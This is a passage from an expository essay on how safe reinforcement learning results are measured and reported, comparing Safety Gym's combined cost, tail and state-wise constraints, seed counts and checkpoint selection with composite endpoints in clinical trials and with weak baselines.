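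Later papers make similar allowances. Li and colleagues describe the Lagrangian method that finished slightly above its limit of 20 as satisfying its constraints. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls it a minor violation when its own method, Marvel, has costs of 20.5 and 20.9 against a limit of 20. But in the paper's main table, any cost above 20 disqualifies a method, including a rival with a cost of 22.1 that would otherwise have had the highest reward on its task at that stage of training.

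Even with a cost limit of zero, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts average costs of up to 0.03 as a success. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, that allows up to about 45 unsafe steps in 1,500 test episodes.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) argues that whether a little more cost is acceptable in return for more reward depends on the task and is generally unclear. It therefore counts the training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal without violating any constraint. This avoids having to weight cost against reward, and an idle robot gets no credit. However, an episode with one unsafe step and an episode with a hundred both count as failures.

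### Costs during training

The cost rate includes the unsafe steps an agent takes while it is still learning. Ray and colleagues expected researchers to train more agents in the real world, where a collision during training does as much damage as one afterwards. They acknowledged that their choice of measure was "potentially controversial" and gave several arguments for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike a total, it can be compared between runs of somewhat different lengths. It is also easy to compare with the limit, since a run with 1,000-step episodes stays within a limit of 25 on average if its cost rate is at most 0.025.

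The paper also argues for counting all costs, including those below the limit, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that safety requirements have a saturation point. If the requirements do saturate, there is little reason to prefer a training run with 5 unsafe steps per episode to one with 20 when both are below the limit.

The weakness they admit is that the cost rate does not distinguish steady costs from oscillating ones. A very long run can also average away a dangerous beginning. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs safe reinforcement learning on graphics processors, measure cumulative violation instead. They take the cost above the limit at each point in training, average it over the run and divide by the limit:

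$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

Here *C*(*t*) is the average cost per episode after *t* training steps, and training goes from step *T₀* to step *T₁*. Three invented training runs, each with a cost limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, show how the two measures differ.

| Cost per episode during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
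|---|---|---|
| 5 throughout | 0.005 | 0 |
| 20 throughout | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0 for half of training, 40 for the other half | 0.020 | 0.30 |

The cost rate separates the first run from the other two, and cumulative violation separates the last run from the first two. Neither measure ranks all three runs, so a paper on safety during training needs to report both.

The same difference affects the size of a reported improvement. In the Safety Gym results, CPO's violation is 23 times that of PPO-Lagrangian, but its cost rate is only 2.6 times as high. One reason is that the cost rate includes costs below the limit and costs from early training, when PPO-Lagrangian has not yet learned to avoid hazards either.

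Tomilin and colleagues found that algorithms can exceed a cost limit during training and still finish within it. They tested eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. P3O, which raises its penalty when an agent violates the constraint, had the highest reward among the safe methods in 8 of the 24 cases, more than any other algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward in only 2 but stayed within the limit in 96% of cases, compared with 71% for P3O. The researchers also compared violations during training for four of the algorithms at the easiest level. P3O had the most violations on every task but one. On a task in which a humanoid must walk without going too fast, it exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average over training. Two of the other three methods also exceeded the limit while training on that task, but all four finished within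 it.

How much the costs incurred during training matter depends on where the training takes place. A simulated humanoid in CRAX trains for 500 million steps of 0.015 seconds, which would take a real robot about 87 days of continuous operation. Nobody is likely to train a physical humanoid that way, so the falls during training are harmless, and the final policy's costs should get most of the weight. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, people would suffer the costs incurred during training.

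Some researchers leave out the early stage of training. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often the average cost exceeds the limit, but only after the first 30% of training. This is a fair test of whether an algorithm has stabilized, but a weak test of safe exploration, because an agent is likely to be most dangerous when it has learned almost nothing.

### Average episodes and worst episodes

A trained policy that meets a cost limit on average can still have some very bad episodes. Li and colleagues explain that this is common because a robot that hits an obstacle is more likely to be in danger for the next few steps, so one violation leads to others and a few episodes accumulate very large costs.

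Researchers can put the limit on the mean cost, on the worst episodes, or on each state. If *C* is the cost of an episode and *c* the cost of a single step, the conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\,C \mid \text{worst } 10\%\ \text{of episodes}\,]\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c(s,a)]\le d\ \ \text{for every state } s$$

The middle quantity is the conditional value at risk, and the 10% is also a choice. The limit in the last condition applies to a single step, so it is on a different scale from the others.

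A limit of 25 on the mean cost allows the worst tenth of episodes to average up to 250 if the rest have zero cost. To show how this affects a ranking, we can compare the earlier example, a policy with 200 unsafe steps in every tenth episode, with two other invented policies.

| Unsafe steps | Mean | Mean of worst 10% | Episodes above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every episode | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 0 in nine episodes, 200 in the tenth | 20 | 200 | 10% |
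| 30 in every episode | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Of the three policies, only the one with 30 unsafe steps in every episode fails a limit of 25 on mean cost. It passes a limit of 50 on the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, but the policy with occasional disasters fails. All three fail if every state must be safe. When the limit is zero, the choice of condition makes almost no difference, because costs cannot be negative and a mean of zero therefore rules out unsafe steps.

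Ranking agents by the frequency of violations can give a different result from ranking them by size in real experiments too. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents that control a simulated four-legged robot. A-Lag went over its cost budget in 18.4% of episodes, by about 12 on average, while Safe AD went over in 35.6%, by about 6. Multiplying frequency by size gives both an average excess of about 2.2 across all episodes. Compared with a multiplier of zero, A-Lag's penalty multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23, so whether it made the robot safer depends on which measure is used.

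*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* argues that constraints on every state are essential for driving and for robots that handle objects, and that the usual cumulative-cost framework does not consider them. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this stricter standard in its tests, counting an episode as safe only if every state satisfies every constraint.

Still, the mean remains the most common measure. Tomilin and colleagues constrain only the mean cost and list this among their limitations. One practical reason is that the tail is harder to estimate. Tomilin and colleagues test each final policy on 128 episodes, so the worst 10% is about 13 episodes and the worst 1% is only one. The variety of alternatives may be another obstacle. Wachi, Shen and Sui write in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the field's diversity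 makes it difficult to understand systematically.

An algorithm designed for one kind of constraint can also perform poorly when tested under another. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with a constraint on individual steps and tests them on Safety Gymnasium, which uses cumulative cost. On the button-pressing task for the Car robot, one version of its method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between the two kinds of constraint, which seems right, but a user who needed a cumulative limit would still have to choose another method.

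### Consecutive unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a sum of costs does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode. A robot that often enters hazards but leaves at once gets a low value, and one that stays in a hazard gets a high value, even if their cost rates are the same.

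EMCC works poorly on its own. It rates an agent with a single run of 10 unsafe steps as worse than one with 50 separate unsafe steps, even though the first has a fifth of the total cost. Duration is also a doubtful guide to severity for some kinds of harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, measured the longest unbroken violation in each unsafe episode. Excessive force typically lasted 50 to 200 milliseconds. When a robot pushed a nearby object more than 5 millimetres out of place, the violation lasted over two seconds because the object stayed where it was. Both EMCC and a count of unsafe steps would therefore rate a displaced cup as much worse than a hard blow. For force, *SafeVLA-Bench* describes the depth of a violation as more informative than its length.

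EMCC does not seem to be widely used, but other papers use measures with a similar purpose. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest violation rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps, since an overall rate can miss a short burst of violations after conditions change. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks a simulated patient's blood lactate against a threshold of 4 mmol/L. It reports how long the level stays at or above the threshold, how high it gets, and the area between the curve and the threshold, which combines duration and severity. Reporting these measures separately lets a reader distinguish a brief, dangerous spike from a long, slight elevation.

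### How many runs, and which checkpoint?

All these measures vary from one training run to the next. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task. To test whether so few seeds give reliable results, Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped for most of training, so their ranking remained unclear. On two tasks, three seeds understated the variation, giving a narrower interval than 20 seeds because the first three runs happened to agree.

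They chose ten seeds for their main results and describe the gains beyond five as small. That is a little harsh on the extra seeds. If scores are roughly normal with standard deviation *s*, the half-width for *n* seeds is

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *t* is the usual multiplier for small samples. This gives 1.24*s* for five seeds and 0.72*s* for ten, a reduction of about 40%, which could easily settle a close comparison. Even with ten seeds, the half-width on the hardest tasks was about 30% of the mean. Extra test episodes are no substitute for seeds, since 1,500 episodes from five training runs still provide only five examples of what the algorithm produces.

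Researchers also have to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy from training, to test. Chen and colleagues report results at 20% and 100% of training. On one task with a cost limit of 20, an agent trained from scratch had a cost of 75.4 at 20% of training. By the end, its cost was 5.6 and it had the highest reward of any method within the limit, slightly ahead of Marvel. On another task, its cost rose from 0 to 28.8. Using the final checkpoint is simple, but when costs oscillate, the result depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

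Choosing the best checkpoint creates a different problem, because its score tends to be too high on the tasks used to choose it. If ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 32 tasks, the best will score about 64% on average, assuming independent errors. *SafeBranch* (2026), a paper on safety training for agents in simulated environments, selects checkpoints by a safety score on 32 tasks and reports results on the same 32, from a single seed. The paper discloses this and includes the other checkpoints' scores, but its headline figures are probably too high.

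*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoids most of this bias. For each of ten seeds, it uses ten episodes to select a checkpoint and then tests that checkpoint on 1,000 episodes. Ten episodes are too few to find the best checkpoint reliably, but a poor choice makes the method look worse, so it doesn't inflate the result. For language models, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly recommends fixing the choice of checkpoint before an independent test and comparing that checkpoint with the final one. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), the main leads held under three different selection rules, but several rankings decided by less than a point changed.

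For reporting results, Tomilin and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, which recommends giving confidence intervals and summarising runs by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half. This mean is a good summary of reward because a few odd runs affect it less, but it can be a bad summary of cost because it discards the most dangerous quarter of the runs. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, also leaves out extreme results, in this case data points more than three standard deviations from the rest. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses the interquartile mean too, but adds the largest violation in 10,000 episodes and the safety rate of the worst seed, so readers can see what the averaging removed.

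## What is hidden when different harms are added into one score?

Medical researchers often combine different harms into one outcome because the harm they care about most has become too rare to study alone. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* illustrates this with heart attack trials. In the control group of a 1986 trial, 13% of patients died in hospital. A trial would need 3,028 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a 30% relative reduction from that rate. By 1993, a clot-dissolving drug had lowered the death rate to 6.3%, and detecting the same relative reduction would take 6,276 patients. Detecting a more realistic reduction of 10% would take 63,282.

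Counting strokes, new heart attacks or readmissions along with deaths gives a trial the events it would lack if it counted only deaths. It also replaces several statistical tests with one. When four outcomes are tested separately at the usual 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one will show a difference by luck.

### The arithmetic of a composite

Suppose that no patient has more than one of the events. Let *pᵢ* be the rate of event *i* in the control group and *RRᵢ* its relative risk, which is the treated group's rate divided by the control group's. The relative risk for the composite is then

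$$RR_{\text{composite}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,RR_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The combined score is an average that gives common harms more weight than rare ones, regardless of severity. A hypothetical treatment that raises deaths could therefore appear to reduce harm overall if it prevents more readmissions than it causes deaths.

| Event | Control group | Treated group | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.10 |
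| Readmission | 9.0% | 6.3% | 0.70 |
| Death or readmission | 10.0% | 7.4% | 0.74 |

A paper could truthfully report a 26% reduction in "death or readmission" even if, among 1,000 treated patients, 27 fewer returned to hospital and one more died. With the same drop in readmissions, the combined rate would still fall as long as the death rate stayed below 3.7%.

The timing of events also affects a composite score, because most trials count only each patient's first event. If a patient has a heart attack and dies a month later, the composite includes the heart attack but not the death. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* describes an invented trial with 91 patients in each group. In the control group, 49 go into hospital during the first 50 days and nobody dies. In the treated group, 49 die, all after day 100. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two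 groups, is 0.68 in favour of the treatment, even though all the deaths are in the treated group. The confidence interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups.

### What audits of trials found

In real trials, severe events tend to be rarer, and treatments tend to affect them less. Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues (2007), in *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, examined 114 trials of heart treatments from six leading journals. Eleven physicians sorted the components of the composite end points by their importance to patients.

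| Importance | Example | Median rate in control groups | Pooled relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Death | 3.3–3.7% | 0.92 |
| Critical | Large heart attack | 3.3–3.7% | 0.93 |
| Major | Other non-fatal heart attack | 3.3–3.7% | 0.85 |
| Moderate | Admission for angina | 12.3% | 0.75 |
| Minor | Angina without admission | 8.0% | 0.67 |

Using typical figures from this table, suppose deaths occur at 3.5% with a relative risk of 0.92, and a moderate event such as hospital admission occurs at 12.3% with a relative risk of 0.75. The formula gives the composite a relative risk of 0.79, so a treatment that lowers deaths by 8% appears to reduce "death or hospital admission" by 21%. Among the 84 composites with enough data, 54% combined events that differed at least moderately both in importance and in how much the treatment affected them. The audit found no clear link with industry funding,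 so unequal composites look more like a habit of the field than a commercial tactic.

Researchers also describe composites inconsistently. Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) read 40 trials published in 2008 for *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*. In 13 of them, the definition of the composite changed between the abstract, the methods and the results. Eight changed only the wording, for example by leaving it unclear whether a heart attack had to be fatal, but the other five added or dropped a component.

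In 16 of the 40 trials, the treatment had a statistically significant effect on the composite but not on its most important component. The abstracts of 11 of these implied that the effect extended to that component. This is a strict judgement, since nine of the 11 only used a collective name such as "major cardiovascular events", as cardiologists normally do. Still, a patient who read that a drug reduced such events would probably assume that it prevented deaths. The pattern in the invented example occurred in one other trial, where the treatment significantly reduced the composite of death and non-fatal heart attack but significantly increased deaths.

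Combining events also gives researchers many possible outcomes to choose from. Eight candidate events can form 247 different composites of two or more events. Cordoba and colleagues found four trials whose researchers had constructed a composite after the fact. In three of them, the planned composite had shown no significant effect but the new one did. One of these teams dropped angina and chest pain from its composite and added stroke, which lowered the p-value from 0.68 to 0.008.

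### Do composites usually exaggerate?

Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou (2026), in *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, measured the mismatch between a composite and its key component. They took eight trials of newer drugs for chronic kidney disease, which reported 38 composites between them, and calculated

$$\text{BACO}=\frac{\ln HR_{\text{composite}}}{\ln HR_{\text{key event}}}$$

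*HR* is the hazard ratio, and the key event is either kidney failure or death from cardiovascular disease. A value of 1 means that the effect on the composite is the same as the effect on the key event. If the value is above 1, the composite overstates the effect on the key event, and if it is between 0 and 1, the composite understates it. A negative value means that the two effects go in opposite directions.

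When the key event made up 50% to 75% of a composite's events, most values fell between 0.8 and 1.2. When it made up less than a quarter, the composite most often understated the effect. The number of components had no clear influence. The link with the key event's share is largely arithmetic, since the effect on a composite made up mainly of kidney failures will be close to the effect on kidney failure alone. It is still a good reason to look at the event counts first.

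A larger review, *Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials*, used the same ratio to compare composites with deaths in 91 trials from 2019 and 2020. It found evidence of a mismatch in 23 trials. The composite understated the effect on deaths in 17 of these and showed an effect in the opposite direction in the other six. It did not significantly overstate the effect in any trial.

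That is only weak evidence that composites don't exaggerate, because the test is poor at detecting exaggeration. A composite overstates the effect when the effect on deaths is small, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives a very uncertain ratio. In DAPA-CKD, one of the kidney trials, the hazard ratio was 0.61 for the composite and 0.81 for cardiovascular death, so the BACO value is about 2.3. Its 95% confidence interval, by the formula that Bellos and colleagues use, runs from below 0 to above 5, so even a gap this wide would not count as statistically significant overstatement.

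A combined score can also understate an effect. *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints* (Kristensen, Pareek and colleagues, 2022) describes TRACER, a trial of a drug for patients with acute heart disease. The drug had no significant effect on the primary outcome, which included admissions for angina and urgent operations to reopen arteries, but it had a significant effect on the narrower composite of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke.

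### Three trials and their components

DREAM tested whether the drug rosiglitazone could prevent type 2 diabetes in people at high risk of it. The primary outcome was diabetes or death. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues set out the components:

| Outcome | Rosiglitazone (2,635 people) | Placebo (2,634 people) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 306 | 686 | 0.40 (0.35–0.46) |
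| Diabetes | 280 | 658 | 0.38 (0.33–0.44) |
| Death | 30 | 33 | 0.91 (0.55–1.49) |

Diabetes diagnoses made up about 95% of the placebo group's events. If the drug had doubled deaths to 66, the composite would still have fallen by about half. The trial is good evidence that rosiglitazone delays or prevents a diagnosis of diabetes, but it provides almost no evidence about survival.

In the CRISTAL trial, a minor component of the combined score counted against a treatment. The trial tested whether aspirin was no worse than enoxaparin at preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements. Symptomatic clots occurred in 3.5% of patients on aspirin and 1.8% of those on enoxaparin, so the researchers could not show that it was. Most of the gap came from clots below the knee (2.4% against 1.2%), which are arguably the least important kind. Clots higher in the leg occurred in 0.2% of each group.

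Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues use the CRISTAL trial as an example of a composite whose parts differ in severity. Even clots in the lungs, which can kill, occurred more often with aspirin (1.1% against 0.6%), though the interval for that difference runs from 0.19 percentage points fewer to 1.08 more. A surgeon who dismissed the overall result because of the minor clots would therefore have no good evidence that aspirin was as good at preventing the dangerous ones.

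EXCEL compared stents with bypass surgery in patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery. After five years, the two groups did not differ significantly on the composite of death, stroke and heart attack. Deaths alone were more common with stents, with an odds ratio of 1.38 and a confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.85. The excess may be chance, because the interval only just excludes 1 and the researchers could have singled out any of several components. But a patient choosing between the two procedures would want to know about the excess, which the composite does not show.

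### Safety Gym's single cost

Safety Gym has five kinds of things for a robot to avoid: hazards (circles on the floor that it can drive through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. Ray and colleagues' software records a separate cost for each kind at every step. It can also combine the costs, as a sum or as an indicator that is 1 if any cost is above zero. In their benchmark, they used the indicator and put one limit on it.

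Of the 18 benchmark tasks with constraints, 12 penalise more than one kind of harm. In the button tasks, entering a circle, hitting a gremlin and pressing the wrong button each carry a cost of 1, and a robot that does all three in the same step still receives a cost of only 1. Here are three invented policies for such a task, with a cost limit of 25. The figures are average steps per episode.

| Policy | Steps in a hazard | Steps touching a gremlin | Steps doing both | Indicator cost | Sum of costs |
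|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 32 |

A paper comparing policy B with policy A would report that the cost had fallen by 27% and that the robot was now safe, even though the robot would collide with moving objects for two and a half times as long. Policy C also passes, although its collisions have tripled and its separate costs add up to more than policy A's. It passes because eight of its collision steps happen inside a hazard, where they add nothing to the indicator.

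Training an algorithm on the combined cost does not discourage such exchanges. The algorithm does best by cutting the unsafe steps it can avoid with the least loss of reward. Because the count also depends on duration, crossing a circle slowly can add more cost than knocking into a gremlin. The easier goal tasks contain a vase and the easier pushing tasks contain a pillar, but hitting either adds no cost.

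Later researchers kept the single cost. *SafeDreamer* (2023) follows Ray and colleagues in merging all safety requirements into one constraint, and *Safe CoR* (2024) counts entering a hazard and colliding with an obstacle as the same violation. Even a cost for one kind of harm can give slight and serious cases the same score. In the speed-limit tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), each step over the limit costs 1, whether the agent is just above it or at twice the limit.

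Some of the costs used by Tomilin and colleagues grow with severity. The cost rises with depth into a hazard region and with height above a limit, but speeding and leaving the permitted area incur a flat cost per step. Graded costs are better for comparing harms of one kind, but to add different kinds together, someone must still decide how many centimetres of excess height are as bad as one collision.

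The mathematics of constrained reinforcement learning doesn't require a single cost. Ray and colleagues give the general form, in which each of *k* harms has its own expected cost and its own limit:

$$J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i\qquad i=1,\dots,k$$

With a limit of 20 on hazard steps and 5 on gremlin steps, policy B would fail. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents under several costs at once, one of them for crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle. It describes these tasks as challenging and examines how its method performs as the number of constraints grows, so separate limits may make training harder. They also add more arbitrary limits, which is a drawback because most single limits already have little justification.

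Measuring each harm separately is easier than setting a separate limit for each, and can be informative by itself. For instance, *SafeVLA-Bench* found that excessive force and displaced objects differed in how long they lasted, which a combined count of unsafe steps would have hidden. A language model's overall harm rate also hides differences if it counts insults together with instructions for making weapons.

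The comparison with medicine is imperfect because Safety Gym counts every unsafe step, whereas most trials count only each patient's first event. The robot's score therefore includes repeated harm that a trial's composite leaves out. The best reason to use a composite in a trial is that recruiting more patients is expensive. That reason hardly applies to a simulator. If collisions are rare, researchers can usually run the finished policy for longer and count them.

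### When adding harms together is reasonable

Composite outcomes can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* reviewed 194 trials and found a median of 409 participants in those with a composite outcome and 584 in the others. The trials with composites were about as likely to reach statistical significance (19.7% against 17.8%), so using a composite doesn't obviously make a positive result more likely in that field.

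A composite score can also measure the net effect of a treatment that reduces one harm but increases another. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues describe a trial in which heart patients given the blood thinner bivalirudin had fewer major bleeds than those given heparin (3.1% against 4.6%) but more heart attacks (5.6% against 4.8%). The composite, which also included deaths and urgent operations, was nearly equal (8.3% against 8.7%). That would be a fair summary if a bleed and a heart attack were equally bad, but a patient who feared heart attacks more would need the separate figures.

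Medical reviewers check whether the components of a composite outcome matter about equally to patients, whether the more and less serious ones occur about equally often, and whether the treatment affects them to a similar degree. HOPE, a trial of the heart drug ramipril, does well on all three criteria. The relative risk was 0.78 for the composite, 0.74 for cardiovascular death, 0.80 for heart attack and 0.68 for stroke, so the combined figure describes each component reasonably well.

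Whether a combined score hides anything important depends mostly on whether the harms in it matter equally. McCoy (2018), in *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, points out that if the components matter equally, it makes no difference how the reduction is distributed among them. It is hard to judge whether the harms in Safety Gym's button tasks matter equally, since simulated harms have no real consequences to compare.

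Regulators also examine each component of a combined score. In LIFE, a trial of the blood pressure drug losartan, the composite of cardiovascular death, stroke and heart attack fell by 13%. Only the fall in strokes was statistically significant, and heart attacks were slightly more common with losartan. McCoy reports that the US Food and Drug Administration limited the drug's labelling to stroke. The European Medicines Agency adds that a treatment should at least not make the more important components worse, a condition that would suit robots too. Under this rule, policy B would not count as an improvement on policy A if collisions were the more important harm.

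### Component tables, ranks and weights

The simplest remedy is to print every component beside the composite. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, encourages this, preferably in the main text rather than an appendix. In the audit by Ferreira-González and colleagues, only 68% of trials gave complete figures. Component results in a trial are often too imprecise to support firm conclusions, as with the 63 deaths in DREAM. The Safety Gym software already records the separate costs, so a table would take almost no extra work.

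Another remedy is to rank the outcomes. The win ratio, which statisticians proposed in 2012, compares patients in pairs, one from each group. If one of the two died first, the other patient wins. If death doesn't decide the matter, the comparison moves to the next most serious event, such as stroke, and then to readmission. Pairs that remain undecided are ties, and the result is

$$\text{win ratio}=\frac{\text{pairs won by treated patients}}{\text{pairs lost by treated patients}}$$

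The win ratio ignores ties, so it can make a small effect look large. Suppose treated patients win 3 pairs out of 100, lose 2 and tie the rest. The win ratio is 1.5, but the treatment has prevented only one event per 100 patients.

Ranking also doesn't guarantee that the serious outcomes determine the result. TRILUMINATE tested a clip that repairs a leaking heart valve. It ranked death or valve surgery first, then hospital admission for heart failure, then improvement in quality of life. The win ratio was 1.48 in favour of the clip, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.13, yet deaths and admissions hardly differed between the groups. Quality of life accounted for most of the wins, and patients rated it knowing which treatment they had received. Six-minute walking distance, a more objective measure, showed no difference. About 40% of pairs were ties, and counting half of them as wins and half as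 losses reduces the ratio to 1.28.

For robots, researchers could compare episodes from two policies first on collisions and then on time spent in hazards. Less time in hazards could then no longer make up for extra collisions. But this strict ranking ignores time in hazards whenever collisions differ, so an episode with three collision steps and 900 hazard steps would beat one with four collision steps and no hazard steps.

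Weighting the harms avoids this problem, provided someone can supply the weights. One expert panel gave death a weight of 1, stroke 0.47 and heart attack 0.38. *Are component endpoints equal?* (Vaanholt, Kok and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 160 people who had just had a stent or bypass operation, and 81% rejected equal weighting. Their weights differed from the panel's. On a scale where death within 24 hours was 1, a disabling stroke scored 1.209, recurrent angina 0.300 and a repeat stent procedure 0.008. The most educated patients rated death worse than disabling stroke, so the weights also depend on which patients are asked.

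The choice of weights can change whether a treatment appears to do more good than harm. The invented treatment at the start of this section caused one extra death per 1,000 patients and prevented 27 readmissions. It does more good than harm only if a readmission is more than 1/27 as bad as a death, a weight of about 0.037. Under the patients' weights, the treatment would be harmful on balance if each readmission were for a repeat stent, but clearly beneficial if each were as bad as recurrent angina.

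Researchers can change a result by choosing among these methods. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues describe a reanalysis of GLOBAL LEADERS, a trial of blood-thinning treatment after stenting, that applied five methods to a broad composite. The standard first-event analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.94, and a weighted analysis gave 0.93. Two methods that count repeated events gave 0.92, and the win ratio was 1.05 in the treatment's favour. The estimates barely differ, but only the two that count repeated events were statistically significant, so a researcher who picked a method after seeing all five results could have reported either a success or a failure.

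## How much of an improvement comes from the baseline?

A reported improvement is the difference between a new system's results and a baseline's, so it grows if the new system is better or the baseline is worse. A baseline may be weak because it ignores safety, because nobody tuned it well, because better methods have appeared since, or because the test conditions suit the new method. Researchers often disclose these weaknesses in an appendix, leaving readers to work out how much of the improvement they explain.

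### Baselines that ignore safety

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often include a baseline agent trained for reward alone. Ray and colleagues used one to show that doing well at their tasks does not automatically produce safe behaviour. The baseline is sensible for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of progress because almost any method that takes safety into account will beat it.

One example is the speed-limited humanoid in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark. PPOCost is the crudest safe method they tested, since it only subtracts each cost from the reward. PPOPID is a Lagrangian method with a controller that damps swings in the penalty.

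| Method | Reward | Cost | Reduction in cost from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,376 | 1,153.0 | |
| PPOCost | 2,221 | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | 99.0% |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | 98.8% |

A paper that compared PPO-Lagrangian only with PPO could report a 99% reduction in unsafe behaviour. Subtracting a fixed penalty from PPO's reward reduces unsafe behaviour slightly more. Compared with that simpler method, PPO-Lagrangian's adjustable penalty increases reward by about 10% but doesn't improve safety.

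PPO can also show that a cost limit is too loose to test a safety mechanism, as behaviour cloning did on CarGoal1. On the easiest versions of two other CRAX tasks, walking under a low ceiling and stepping around hazards, PPO finishes with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, within the limit of 25.

### The dispute over CPO

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that CPO kept to the cost limit less well than the Lagrangian methods. This reversed the results of *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues that introduced CPO. Joshua Achiam was first author of that paper and a joint first author of the Safety Gym paper, so a wish to make CPO look bad is unlikely to explain the reversal.

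The two kinds of method respond differently to their own errors. At each update, CPO looks for a small change Δ in the policy's parameters that solves an approximate version of the whole problem:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c+b^{\top}\Delta\le d,\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$$

Here *g* and *b* are the gradients of the expected reward and the expected cost, so the first two expressions predict how the change will affect each. *H* measures how much the change alters the agent's behaviour, and the last condition keeps the change small enough for the predictions to be roughly right. If the estimate of *b* is poor, the cost ends up above the limit, and the next update is calculated from scratch with the same kind of error.

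A Lagrangian method instead carries its penalty weight λ over from one update to the next:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

If the cost stays at 40 with a limit of 25, λ rises by 15η at every update, where η is the step size. The method can therefore correct for errors it does not model, though it may overshoot and oscillate.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. Greater difficulty is a plausible reason for the reversal, but they did not isolate its effect, and other things had also changed. They left out a learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used to adjust the costs. The 2017 comparison relied on looking for fewer or smaller spikes in cost curves, while the 2019 comparison used numerical measures. Ray and colleagues also tuned every class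 of algorithm by hand and warned that the results might not be the best each could achieve.

Later work has not ranked the algorithms consistently. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), CPO learned a good policy on two small tasks and PPO-Lagrangian did not. The paper attributes this to the slow adjustment of the penalty. The penalty weight, λ, started at 10 in this experiment, while CRAX starts it at 0. With 20,000 steps between updates, a million steps of training allow only 50 updates. If each update lowered λ by 0.035, a common step size, λ would still be above 8 at the end. The starting value may therefore explain much of PPO-Lagrangian's failure.

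Spoor and colleagues (2025) studied this sensitivity in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by training agents with many fixed values of λ and plotting the reward and cost for each. Small changes in λ could make a large difference to the results, and they found no general rule for choosing the best value. Updating λ automatically matched the best fixed value and sometimes beat it, but λ also oscillated. A controller like PPOPID's reduced the oscillation, though it needed careful tuning to do better across tasks. "PPO-Lagrangian" in a results table can therefore refer to many different baselines, some much stronger than others.

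### How far tuning can move a ranking

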